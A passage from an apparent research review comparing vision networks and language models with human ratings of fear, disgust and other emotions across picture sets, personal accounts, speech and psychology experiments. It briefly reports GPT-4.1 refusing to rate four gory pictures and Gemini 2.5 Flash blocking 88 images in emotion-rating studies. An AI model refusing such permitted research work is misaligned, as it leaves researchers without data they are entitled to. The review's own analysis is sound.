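Networks that learn from pictures and captions together do better than purely visual ones. The best version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions, scored 0.870, compared with 0.729 for the best purely visual network. But a caption such as "a picture of a beautiful sunset" includes somebody's reaction, so CLIP may have learned something about emotion from the captions. It also learned from far more pictures. When Conwell and colleagues compared networks that had all learned from the same images, those trained with captions beat the purely visual ones by less than 0.05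 at two network sizes and not at all at a third.

### Asking a language model directly

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, need no readout because a researcher can show one a photograph and ask how frightening it is. The meaning still comes from people, who wrote the text and captions that the model learned from.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Emulate Human Normative Judgments on Emotional Visual Scenes*, Romeo and Testolin (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate pictures from the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS), a set of 1,356 photographs. Earlier researchers had shown the set to 204 people, mostly Poles and other Europeans. Another 124 people had rated 510 of the pictures for six emotions, including fear and disgust. Romeo and Testolin told each model to "pretend to be a human subject participating in a psychological experiment"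 and averaged ten answers per question.

GPT-4o's ratings came closest to the human averages, correlating with them at 0.84 for fear, 0.80 for disgust, 0.91 for valence and 0.77 for arousal. The difference between fear and disgust probably means little, because another measure of agreement was higher for disgust (0.85) than for fear (0.74). GPT-4o often overestimated the strength of people's emotions.

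The models' explanations often described their ratings as guesses about how people would typically react. The models may therefore have relied on knowledge about people, just as Dennett would have to rely on knowledge about bridges to pretend to be a suspension bridge. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but they fit theory-theory better than simulation theory. Occasionally, an explanation was instead written as if the model were a person, with statements such as "I am hungry" or "I am a vegetarian".

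Newer models do better on fear and disgust. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) tested several on NAPS, the older International Affective Picture System (IAPS), and 480 AI-generated images designed to evoke particular emotions. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at least 0.86 for both emotions on all three sets. The human ceiling on IAPS was 0.95 for fear and 0.97 for disgust.

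Two other studies used the OASIS photographs, so their results can be compared directly with those of the vision networks. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, and *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 more recent models. The table gives the correlations with average human ratings.

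| Pictures | System | Fear | Disgust | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | Average object-recognition network with a fitted readout | – | – | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| OASIS | GPT-4o | – | – | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| OASIS | Median of 17 recent models | – | – | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| NAPS | GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| NAPS | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| IAPS | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
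| AI-generated | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.39 |

The median of the 17 language models accounts for about 81% of the explainable variation in valence on OASIS, by the noise-ceiling formula, compared with 45% for the average vision network with its readout. The language models have no such advantage for arousal.

The pictures evidently contain the information needed to predict arousal, even though arousal is partly a matter of a pounding heart and sweaty hands. Vision networks have no bodies, yet their readouts predicted arousal slightly better than valence, so the lack of a body probably doesn't explain the language models' weak results. Language models may do worse because they have to guess what people mean by the arousal scale, while a readout learns how people use it from their ratings. People also don't agree very well among themselves, and on the AI-generated images, two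 halves of the human raters agreed at only 0.69. The way researchers ask may matter too. Ogg and colleagues, who got the best result for arousal, told GPT-4o to use the full range of the scale and averaged 20 runs, whereas Ridoy and colleagues took a single answer.

High correlations for fear and disgust can also hide mistakes, because much of the correlation can come from recognising that pictures of things like sunsets and babies aren't frightening. Judging whether a grim picture mainly frightens or disgusts people is harder. Nowicki and colleagues asked 16 models to name the emotion that people had rated highest for each picture. They scored each emotion out of 100, combining how many of the relevant pictures a model found with how often it was right when it chose that emotion. On IAPS, no model scored above 62 for either fear or disgust. On NAPS, the best scores were 79 for fear and 85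 for disgust.

### Film clips and brain scans

Still pictures are a mild test, and researchers at the University of Turku in Finland also used film. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026), a master's thesis from the project, describes how 519 people watched short clips, mostly from Hollywood films, and rated what they felt. There were 48 scales, including disgust, anxiety and nostalgia, but each person used only nine or ten. GPT-4.1 could not process video, so the researchers gave it eight still frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech. They asked it the same question they asked the people: "To what extent this makes you feel [emotion]?"

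Across all scales, GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.71 for one set of 234 clips and 0.77 for another of 120. Disgust had the highest correlation of any scale in the second set, at 0.95. GPT-4.1's ratings matched the average of ten people about as well as the averages of two groups of five matched each other. This comparison somewhat favours GPT-4.1, because an average of ten people is less noisy than an average of five and so easier to match.

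The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate 300 NAPS pictures that 124 people had already rated. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical difference between its rating and the human average was zero for disgust and 0.31 for fear, but 1.61 for arousal. It tended to overestimate feelings about pictures and underestimate feelings about clips. Suominen suggests that the still pictures did not move people very much. The clips in the first set had music and tones of voice that affected the human viewers but were missing from the frames and transcripts.

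For the brain-imaging part, 97 people had watched clips and pictures in a scanner. The researchers looked for brain areas where activity rose and fell with the ratings of a given emotion. They made one map from human ratings and another from GPT-4.1's ratings, using the same scans for both. The two maps correlated at 0.91 on average for the clips and 0.97 for the pictures.

The match was weaker for the emotions most relevant to this report. For disgust at the clips, the correlation was below 0.80. For fear of the pictures, only 48% of the places that stood out on GPT-4.1's map also stood out on the human one. Responses to the pictures were so weak that most results in that experiment, whether they used GPT-4.1's ratings or people's, failed a stricter statistical test. GPT-4.1's ratings may be good enough to show roughly where the brain responds to emotional scenes, but human ratings are still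 better for locating fear.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

A language model could predict the published ratings without any grasp of emotion if it had memorised them. This is possible in principle for OASIS, because the pictures and ratings are free to download. NAPS is available only on request, and Romeo and Testolin think it extremely unlikely that it was in their models' training data. Ridoy and colleagues gave six models pictures from both sets, and the median correlation for valence was 0.90 on OASIS and 0.89 on NAPS. If the models had relied on memorised ratings, they should have done noticeably worse on NAPS.

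The Turku researchers collected new ratings of the clips and had not published them when they tested GPT-4.1. But people write a great deal about Hollywood films, so a model that recognised a scene might draw on viewers' descriptions of it as terrifying, even if its training data contained no numerical ratings of it.

GPT-4.1 refused to rate four of the 300 pictures. The four showed blood and things like festering wounds, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, blocked 88 images in the tests by Nowicki and colleagues, while newer models from both companies blocked nothing. The gaps are small, but some of them involve the pictures likely to cause the most disgust.

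### Whose feelings the average describes

An average rating can be accurate and still differ from most people's own ratings. When Conwell and colleagues fitted readouts to one person's ratings at a time, the mean correlation fell to 0.381 for arousal and 0.404 for valence. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since one person's ratings are noisier than an average and cover only a quarter of the photographs. But the people whose ratings differed most from everyone else's were the hardest to predict. For beauty, the correlation ranged from 0.674 for the most predictable person to slightly below zero for the least predictable.

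Language models do not by themselves reproduce the variety in people's answers. Romeo and Testolin found that a model's repeated answers varied less than the answers of different people, and so did Ogg and colleagues. A model may therefore correctly predict that people find a picture of a large dog mildly pleasant on average, but give the same answer for someone who was once mauled by a dog.

Ridoy and colleagues tested whether the 17 models could predict how ratings of the OASIS photographs vary with the viewer's age. They asked the models to rate the pictures as a young, middle-aged or older adult, and compared the results with the ratings of real people of different ages. Sixteen of the models rated the pictures as less pleasant on average when answering as an older person. Older people had rated them slightly higher than younger people did, though that difference could be due to chance.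 After allowing for how pleasant each picture was in general, the models' age differences correlated with the real ones at between −0.03 and 0.09, when about 0.6 was attainable.

The models made their largest errors on 54 pleasant but sensitive pictures, mostly of nudity and erotic scenes. They lowered their ratings by an average of 0.85 points when answering as an older person, but people over 60 rated these pictures 0.44 points higher than young people did. Only 25 people over 60 had rated valence, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The models' mistake seems to come from a stereotype of older people, since 32% of their descriptions in the older role mentioned memories, compared with 4% in the younger one. This is the kind of mistake one would expect from someone applying a bad theory, rather than the egocentric error of a simulator.

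In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, telling the model to avoid stereotypes did not help. Showing it how people of different ages had rated other pictures helped it considerably in predicting the direction of the age differences, but a simple rule that used only a picture's average pleasantness did even better. Nowicki and colleagues similarly found that giving two models the age, sex and country of individual raters worsened their predictions more often than it improved them. Adding the rater's mood at the time sometimes improved the predictions slightly.

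### A photograph of a snake

People who rate pictures are safe in front of a screen. *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* (Alrasheed, Alghihab and colleagues, 2025) used a set of 730 pictures, including 133 of snakes and 158 of spiders. Sixty psychology students had rated the pictures from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). The snakes averaged 41.5 and the spiders 35.1, only a little on the unpleasant side of neutral. GPT-4's ratings of the whole set correlated with the students' at 0.87 for valence and 0.72 for arousal. Its ratings were almost as accurate when it worked from written descriptions, so it probably needed mainly to know what each picture showed, such as a snake.

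An agent trained on these ratings would predict that people find snakes mildly unpleasant, which is true of photographs of snakes. The ratings would be a poor guide to what the same students would do if a snake came out from under the desk and they had to judge how close it was and whether they could get away. They also don't record behaviour, so a model could match them perfectly without predicting who would scream, freeze or run. An average of 41.5 could come from students who were all slightly uneasy, or from a few who were horrified and many who were not bothered.

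Photographs leave out even more of what causes disgust. A picture of rotting meat has no smell, and viewers don't have to touch the meat or worry about swallowing it. Sometimes what disgusts people isn't visible. If someone photographed Rozin's glass of juice before the cockroach went in and again after it came out, the two pictures could be identical. A vision network would then have to predict the same feeling for both, however good its readout. A language model could do better if someone told it about the cockroach, and people often mention such things when they write about real events.

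## Language models that predict what people felt in real events

People's written accounts of their own lives include details that a photograph can't show, such as who was to blame or what a glass had contained. Language models can read these accounts, but early tests mostly used invented stories because researchers could control every detail.

Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, built 1,280 questions from 20 background stories. In one story, Amy applies to two colleges. Different versions of the story vary which college she wants, whether she thinks she can influence the decision and which college accepts her. Some questions gave all these facts and asked which of four emotions Amy would feel. Others gave her emotion and asked for a missing fact. About 20 people answered each question, and the researchers counted a model's answer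 as right if it matched the most popular human answer. In one set of stories, individual people chose the most popular emotion 64% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 62% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro also agreed well with people. The models had more trouble working out whether a character had thought an outcome was safe. Claude scored 61% on this and people scored 70%.

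Amy does not exist, so nobody can check what she felt. The right answer was whatever most onlookers expected.

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of real events with those of the people who had lived through them and those of outside readers. It used 1,200 short accounts whose writers had rated 21 of their own appraisals, such as how sudden the event was and who was responsible for it. Five readers had also guessed each writer's ratings. GPT-4's ratings were closer to the readers' average than to the writer's own for 20 of the 21 appraisals. For suddenness, its agreement was 0.77 with the readers and 0.55 with the writers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

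Part of this difference may be statistical, because an average of five readers is less noisy than one author's rating. GPT-4 was also no worse than the readers at judging suddenness, since the readers' average also agreed with the authors at 0.55. GPT-4 seems to have learned how events look to outsiders, along with the mistakes they make.

Whether those mistakes matter depends on what the model is for. A novelist may want to know how readers will expect a character to feel, but someone who asks for help after a death needs a reply to what they actually feel. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrator whose friend's mother had died at 96 after a long illness. When asked how the situation had helped or hurt, the narrator said it had done neither. An observer who read the story and answered for the narrator wrote, "It hurt me as someone who I knew died." If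 researchers had treated the observer's answer as correct, a model that made the same mistake would have scored well.

### A thousand recent events

CAREBench is a set of 1,000 accounts that lets researchers compare models with both narrators and observers. Sun and colleagues recruited people in Britain and the United States. A chatbot asked each of them what had happened in a recent event that affected them emotionally, what they had wanted and how it had left them feeling. It then turned their answers into a story of about 95 words for them to correct.

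The narrators next explained their appraisals in their own words: how much the event mattered, whether they had expected it, how it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control and who was responsible. They rated 22 statements about the event, such as "This situation is under my control." Finally, they picked every emotion they had felt from ten groups of negative emotions and ten of positive ones. For 500 of the stories, five observers read only the story and answered the same questions the way they thought the narrator would.

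The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four smaller open models, two of which had extra training on emotional or counselling text. They told each model to imagine being the person who wrote the story. For emotions, they scored the models and the observers against the narrator's own list using F1, which measures how well two lists overlap. Suppose a narrator reports anger, worry and disgust, and a model answers anger and sadness. The lists share one emotion and contain five entries in total, so the F1 score is

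2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4

F1 ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. A model that named all ten negative emotions would score 2 × 3 ÷ (10 + 3), or 0.46, in this example, so F1 penalises long lists rather lightly.

| What the score covers | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions, averaged over accounts | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
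| Positive emotions, averaged over accounts | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
| Positive emotions, all labels pooled | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.517 |
| Worried, nervous, fearful | 0.633 | 0.733 | 0.752 |
| Panicked, alarmed, freaked out | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.439 |
| Disgust, distaste, revulsion | 0.319 | 0.242 | 0.179 |

Claude and GPT-5.2 were better than the observers at identifying negative emotions, including fear, without ever having been in danger. They also estimated more accurately how good or bad the narrators had felt. Even Llama 3.1, an older open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored 0.601 for negative emotions.

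The models were worse than the observers at identifying positive emotions when every account counts equally, but about as good when all the labels are pooled. They often missed hope. Among narrators who had felt it, observers named it for 60%, Claude for 43% and GPT-5.2 for 32%.

Each observer's list counted separately, so the comparison shows only that the models did better than a typical stranger. Combining the five observers' answers might have produced a better prediction. The observers also judged only half of the stories.

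A more important limitation is that the chatbot asked narrators how the event left them feeling, so many stories contain part of the answer. One narrator, whose family's flight to Disneyland Paris was cancelled just before take-off, wrote that they felt "very, very angry and heartbroken". A model can label this account correctly by recognising the emotion in the narrator's words, which is easier than predicting it from the cancelled flight. CAREBench therefore tests a mixture of recognition and prediction.

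A good score also doesn't show that a model used the narrator's appraisals to reach its answer. Sun and colleagues took cases where the narrator and an observer had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, for example when the narrator felt in control and the observer assumed otherwise. They gave each model the narrator's written explanation, then replaced it with the observer's. The ratings of Claude, GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen 3.5 mostly shifted in the same direction as the human ratings. Llama's ratings shifted much less reliably, although it had beaten the observers at naming negative emotions. Llama may have relied mainly on associations between kinds of events and emotion words.

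These scores are from early 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and they may score higher.

### The disgust that models miss

Overall, the models predicted disgust worse than any other negative emotion, and all six did worse on it than the human observers. The models rarely named disgust. Among narrators who had reported it, observers named it for 32%, Claude for 17% and GPT-5.2 for 11%. When GPT-5.2 did name disgust, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 32% for the observers.

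The models know a fair amount about what disgusts people. They rate disgusting pictures much as people do, and in an experiment by Tak and Gratch with 200 invented stories, GPT-4's disgust ratings correlated with people's at 0.885. However, those stories described events without the character's reaction, and the people who rated them had only read them. The difficulty seems to lie in telling when a real event disgusted a particular person.

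One explanation, suggested by simulation theory, is that observers can imagine the event and notice their own revulsion, while a model has none. But the models have no fear either, and they predicted fear better than the observers did. The explanation could still hold if people rely on their own reactions more for disgust than for fear, perhaps because narrators leave out smells and textures that readers fill in. Nobody has tested this on CAREBench.

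Sun and colleagues offer a different explanation. The models were weakest at judging responsibility, control and certainty. Responsibility and control help to distinguish one negative emotion from another, and children also learn to understand these two appraisals relatively late. In tests of the four open models, adding the narrator's reasoning about particular appraisals helped most with the emotions that the models had predicted badly. This partly supports the explanation, but it does not explain why the models did well with fear, which also depends on control.

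A third possibility is that the models interpret people's behaviour too charitably. The published figures imply that Claude named worry and sadness almost exactly as often as the narrators did. It named anger only 0.6 times as often and disgust 0.4 times, but love 1.7 times and sympathy 2.8 times. GPT-5.2 shows the same pattern, naming disgust only 0.2 times as often. Americans also use the word "disgust" for cruelty, so some narrators may have been disgusted by what another person did. A model that avoids judging people harshly might then miss both the narrators' anger and their disgust.

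Research on motives makes this more plausible. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave models a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. When the doctor reported the fraud, four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, judged him more concerned for others, and less interested in harming his colleague or helping himself, than human readers did.

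Wu and Shi then examined a smaller open model, Gemma 4 12B, to find out whether it was hiding a harsher opinion. They trained readouts to detect each motive from the model's internal activity, and compared these with the ratings it gave. For malice, the two did not differ reliably. The model hardly represented a wish to harm the colleague, so there was little for it to hide. (Its ratings of duty and concern for others, on the other hand, were higher than its internal activity suggested.)

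The model could still attribute malice to a character when the story gave a reason for it. In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8% and 16% of people said he wanted to harm or embarrass his colleagues, while malice appeared in at most 1% of Gemma's answers. When the researchers added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, that share rose to between 55% and 93%. An equally long sentence about moving an armchair had little effect.

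Models might miss disgust in the same way, recognising it when the story spells out what was revolting but not when readers have to supply the revulsion themselves. This is only an analogy, because Wu and Shi did not study emotions. To test it, one could take CAREBench stories whose narrators had reported disgust and add a sentence saying what was revolting.

### Why explaining can make predictions worse

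Sun and colleagues had each model answer the five appraisal questions in the narrator's place, then gave it those answers along with the story. The models then predicted negative emotions less accurately, even though working out the appraisals first should help if emotions depend on them. Claude's F1 score fell by 0.055 to 0.584, and GPT-5.2's fell by 0.103 to 0.527, which is below the human observers' score. Both models also became less accurate about how bad the narrators had felt.

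The models tended to exaggerate. One narrator had bet on Michigan in a game it lost to Duke. When asked about control, the narrator said there was none, because "I was just watching the game from home." Claude wrote that losing had made it feel "completely powerless and frustrated." If a model rereads its own answer, it finds a stronger emotion than the narrator reported and may treat that guess as evidence.

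When given the narrators' own explanations, the models rated appraisals more accurately and better estimated the strength of negative feelings, but their lists of emotions did not reliably improve. The models could evidently use good information about appraisals that they could not reliably produce themselves.

Gandhi and colleagues found the opposite with their invented stories. Asking models to think step by step raised their agreement with people by about seven percentage points. The stories may explain the difference, because they contain everything needed to judge Amy's feelings and a model only has to combine the facts correctly. A real account leaves gaps that the model has to guess at. The methods also differed. In CAREBench, the models answered several short questions separately, and the researchers switched off any built-in reasoning after a pilot study found that it gave no significant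 benefit. Reasoning might help a newer model more.

### Predicting disagreement among observers

Sensible readers can disagree about whether a narrator was in control or deserved what happened. A careful assistant would recognise such cases and ask. Sun and colleagues tested whether the four open models could recognise them. They had each model rate every story repeatedly, then checked whether its answers varied most on the ratings where the observers disagreed most.

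The four models did poorly at ranking the 22 ratings by how much people disagreed on them. Qwen did best, but its rank correlation was only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. It identified the most disputed rating about 5% of the time, no better than picking at random. Telling the models about an observer's age, background and personality made little difference. Written appraisal reasoning helped somewhat, but the best correlation was still only 0.28. The researchers did not run this test on Claude or GPT-5.2, which might do better.

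### Guessing the writer's own word

CAREBench offers a fixed list of emotions, but outside experiments people choose their own words. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues collected about 33,700 Reddit passages in which writers named their own feelings, then hid the words for those feelings. Their test, EXPRESS, covers 251 emotion words. In one passage, where the hidden word is "afraid", someone has just won a film role and worries that the director will find out about their lack of acting experience.

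The study tested 14 models. Among those that work from instructions, GPT-4o did best, but it found the exact word only 31% of the time. This is a strict standard, since "grateful" counts as wrong if the writer put "thankful". The researchers therefore also translated each word into eight basic emotions and two broader categories, positive and negative. GPT-4o's word matched the writer's on all ten for 39% of the missing words. Showing it four similar passages with their answers raised this to 44%. As in CAREBench, step-by-step reasoning did not help. GPT-4o's score for exact words stayed at 31%, and most of the other models became less accurate.

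The models overused "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed", while people more often wrote plain words such as "scared", "sad" and "tired". The models also tended to understate strong feelings, answering "afraid" where the writer had put "terrified". In CAREBench, models exaggerated emotion instead, so they don't consistently overstate or understate it. They may use whatever wording is typical of the task, which is dramatic in a first-person explanation and milder in a one-word answer.

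EXPRESS partly tests how well a model guesses words. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model designed to fill in blanks, scored 32%, slightly better than GPT-4o, but few people would conclude that it understands emotions better.

Shu and colleagues also showed three emotion experts 213 passages for which GPT-4o and the writer had chosen clearly different emotion words, without revealing who chose which. By majority vote, the experts preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 passages and the writer's for 89. They often disagreed with one another, so the small lead means little. But the result shows that a model's answer can convince expert readers about as often as the writer's own when the two disagree. Judges who rate only how plausible a model's answers sound would miss many of these disagreements.

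Human readers are not very good at matching writers' own emotion labels either. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 Americans to submit their own social media posts and label the emotions in them. Strangers and five models then labelled the same 729 posts. Averaged over 28 categories, F1 was 0.40 for the models, 0.32 for readers who shared the writer's age group, sex and race, and 0.28 for readers who differed on at least two of these. Readers similar to the writer did better, as simulation theory would predict, though they may also know more about how the writer's group expresses itself.

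The models did better than similar readers because they identified more of the emotions that the writers had chosen (half, compared with 29%). When either group named an emotion, it was right 38% of the time. Similar readers did as well as the models or better on grief and sadness.

### Feelings that do not show in speech

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) found a large gap between speakers' and listeners' ratings of emotion in speech too, although a voice might reveal feelings that people choose to leave out of writing. In one of the paper's two collections of speech, people rated their own valence and arousal immediately after each monologue, and observers rated the recordings. The observers' ratings agreed with the speakers' at 0.30 for valence and not at all for arousal, on a score similar to a correlation that also penalises ratings that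 are consistently too high or too low.

Models had the same difficulty. One model, trained on observers' ratings of podcasts, predicted arousal from the sound of the voice. It scored 0.48 against other observers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, most models scored around 0.3. An agent that learns from observers can therefore learn to judge how agitated people sound quite well while learning almost nothing about how agitated they feel.

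Actors in the other collection rated themselves after watching their own recordings. Their ratings agreed with observers' much better, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest this is because the ratings were retrospective. Someone who watches a recording of herself is partly an observer and may judge her feelings from her own face and voice.

The models predicted feelings much better when the subject mattered to the speaker. The researchers had gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rate how personally significant each monologue was from 1 to 5. Its valence predictions agreed with the speakers' ratings at 0.8 for the most significant monologues and close to zero for the least significant. People may express themselves more openly about things that matter to them, or their mood may have little to do with a topic they don't care about. But the same model rated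 significance and predicted feelings, so it might have given high significance scores to monologues whose feelings were easy to predict.

### Telling one bad feeling from another

A small change in a situation can turn one emotion into another. For example, a working lock can turn fear into anger. In *Emotionally Aligned?*, Hota, Zhang and Jokinen tested whether models notice such changes, using 11 short stories based on appraisal theory. Seven aimed at fairly distinct emotions, such as fear, pride and boredom. The other four aimed at anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, which are all unpleasant and differ in subtler ways, such as how urgent the problem is and how much power the person has. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 106 people.

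Four open models accounted for 60% to 68% of the variation in people's intensity ratings for the seven distinct emotions, but only 18% to 37% for the four similar ones. GPT-4o accounted for 61% for the similar emotions, but it overestimated how strong the feelings were. When it had to choose a single emotion for each story, its choices were unrelated to the proportions of people who chose each one.

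Hota and colleagues conclude that language models need an explicit model of appraisal to make such distinctions. Their evidence is thin because the harder comparison used only four stories. Phi-4, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, accounted for 55% of the variation in people's choices, which may reflect the instability of the test more than the ability of either model. The answers also came from people reading invented stories, so the experiment does not show which distinctions matter to people living through real events.

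In a newer test, models name the emotion a person shows in a video clip and explain it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Surface to Depth*, scored the explanations by how closely they resembled reference answers about six aspects of the emotion, including the person's goals, ability to cope and likely next action. GPT-5.2 had the highest explanation score of any general-purpose model, 56 out of 100, but named the right emotion for only 46% of the clips. Gemini 3.6 Flash named it for 59% but scored only 36 for its explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna came between them on both measures. The GPT models received no sound, which may have lowered their accuracy.

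A small model that the researchers trained for the task beat all of these on both measures, with 71 points and 71% accuracy. It learned from explanations produced in the same way as the reference answers, so it may have scored well partly by imitating their wording. Volunteers checked the reference answers against the clips, but the people on screen had not said what they felt. A model could therefore do well on this test and still see emotions as an onlooker would rather than as the person who had them, a difficulty Tak and Gratch found in GPT-4.

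## Models trained on records of human choices and moral judgements

Language models learn about fear and disgust mostly from what people have written about these feelings. Writers leave out what they did not notice or would rather not admit, and they often describe a feeling after it has passed. Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems. If Rozin and his colleagues had only counted sips, they would still have identified people who sincerely but wrongly believed that a sterile cockroach wouldn't bother them. But they could not have told whether a person who left the glass alone was disgusted, suspicious of the experimenter or not thirsty. A model trained on such records might learn what frightened or disgusted people do without learning which feeling makes them do it.

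### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each person's session as text. A typical transcript explains the rules of a game with two slot machines, then lists which machine the person picked each time and how many points they got.

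The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger version of the Llama model tested on CAREBench. Training penalised it only for poor predictions of the choices, not of the rules or the payouts. They also left Llama's own weights alone and added a small correction to each layer. If a layer normally multiplies its input X by a table of weights W, its corrected output is

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Training changes only L₁ and L₂, two narrow tables, while α sets the strength of the correction. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W would hold a million weights, while L₁ and L₂, at the researchers' chosen width of eight, would hold 16,000 between them. Across the whole model, the new weights amount to 0.15% of the old ones, so Centaur keeps nearly everything Llama learned from text.

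Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, or about 56%. The researchers also tested cognitive models, which are equations psychologists devised for particular tasks, such as a rule for how much a payout changes someone's opinion of a slot machine. These averaged 0.56, and Centaur scored better in all but one experiment.

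The researchers then tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training data. Centaur had been trained on an experiment in which people choose between spaceships that usually fly to different planets, where aliens may give them treasure. One test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets and the aliens with genies. Another changed the structure of a game, with three apple trees to choose from instead of the two slot machines in the most similar training experiment. A third used logic questions, a subject the researchers had deliberately kept out of Psych-101.

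| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar experiments, new people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure (three apple trees) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New subject (logic questions) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Scores can't be compared across rows because some tasks offer more possible answers than others. Centaur did best in every row. It also did well on six further experiments, including one on moral dilemmas.

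Centaur's predictions in economic games bear on the dispute between theory and simulation. In an earlier study, people had found it easier to predict other people's moves than those of an artificial agent. Centaur also predicted people's moves better, with 64% accuracy compared with 35% for the agent's. A simulation theorist could say that the human participants had trouble predicting the agent because its mind did not work like theirs. But Centaur presumably did worse on the agent because it had learned from records of people, so the pattern by itself is not a sign of simulation.

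### One experiment with electric shocks

Very little of Psych-101 concerns fear, and none of it seems to concern disgust. Binz and colleagues' preprint, *Centaur* (2024), sorts the experiments into 40 kinds of task. Only one, "aversive learning", involves a physical threat. It contributed 57 people and 18,240 choices, less than 0.2% of the total. In at least ten other tasks, participants can lose points, which people dislike but which is a poor substitute for being in danger. In one card game, for example, a participant can lose 750 points on a single bad card.

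No task is explicitly about disgust, but a cockroach appears in the largest one, which supplies about a quarter of all the choices and asks people to pick the odd one out of three objects. Given a wreck, a bungee and a cockroach, one participant picked the cockroach. It is the only animal of the three, and the participant could have chosen it for that reason, without feeling revulsion.

In the shock experiment, people saw two symbols and estimated the probability that each would bring a shock. They then learned which shocks were coming and received them. The preprint prints the first dozen rounds of one person's session. In those rounds, the person raised the estimate for a symbol after every shock it brought and never lowered an estimate after a safe round. The person may have been afraid of the next shock, or may just not have bothered to move the slider back. The transcript records only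 the numbers, which fit either explanation.

Centaur predicted the estimates better than Llama, scoring 4.07 against 5.11 (lower is better). It typically gave about a 1.7% probability to the exact figure a person entered, compared with 0.6% for Llama. The figures have two decimal places, but people often leave an estimate unchanged. The participant in the printed rounds did so 16 times out of 22. A model could therefore get much of its score by copying the last number.

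Few of the experiments are frightening, partly because the researchers needed public data that they could turn into text without losing much. That rules out most of what a fear experiment measures, such as sweating, startling or how close someone will go to a snake. Binz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Psych-201, the planned successor to their dataset, is open to contributions from other researchers, and they hope it will include social psychology, research on psychiatric conditions and information about individual participants. Such records would be more useful here, especially if they noted which participants were afraid of spiders.

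### Does Centaur use the task or the habit?

Several researchers doubt that Centaur predicts choices by working out what the task requires. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the description of each task from the record of the person's earlier choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models without the task description, but in other tasks it did worse than those models without the earlier choices. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to press the same key again.

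A group at Zhejiang University went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the account of what happened in each round.
- They removed everything except the person's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text contained.

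Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks after the first and third changes, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. The group concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The order to answer "J" is weaker evidence than the other two changes. Centaur had to predict what a participant did, and the rest of the transcript showed that the participant did not press J every time, so a sensible human reader would have ignored the order too. Removing the instructions is also a mild test, because a line such as "you press G and get 90 points" reveals most of how the game works. The choices-only result is harder to dismiss. A string of key presses does not show what the person was trying to achieve, yet with only that input Centaur made better predictions on two tasks than equations designed for the purpose.

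Those equations were at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers had fitted one set of parameters to everybody, while Centaur could adapt to each person from their earlier choices. The altered transcripts also made Centaur's predictions significantly worse on every task, so it had been using the information that was removed.

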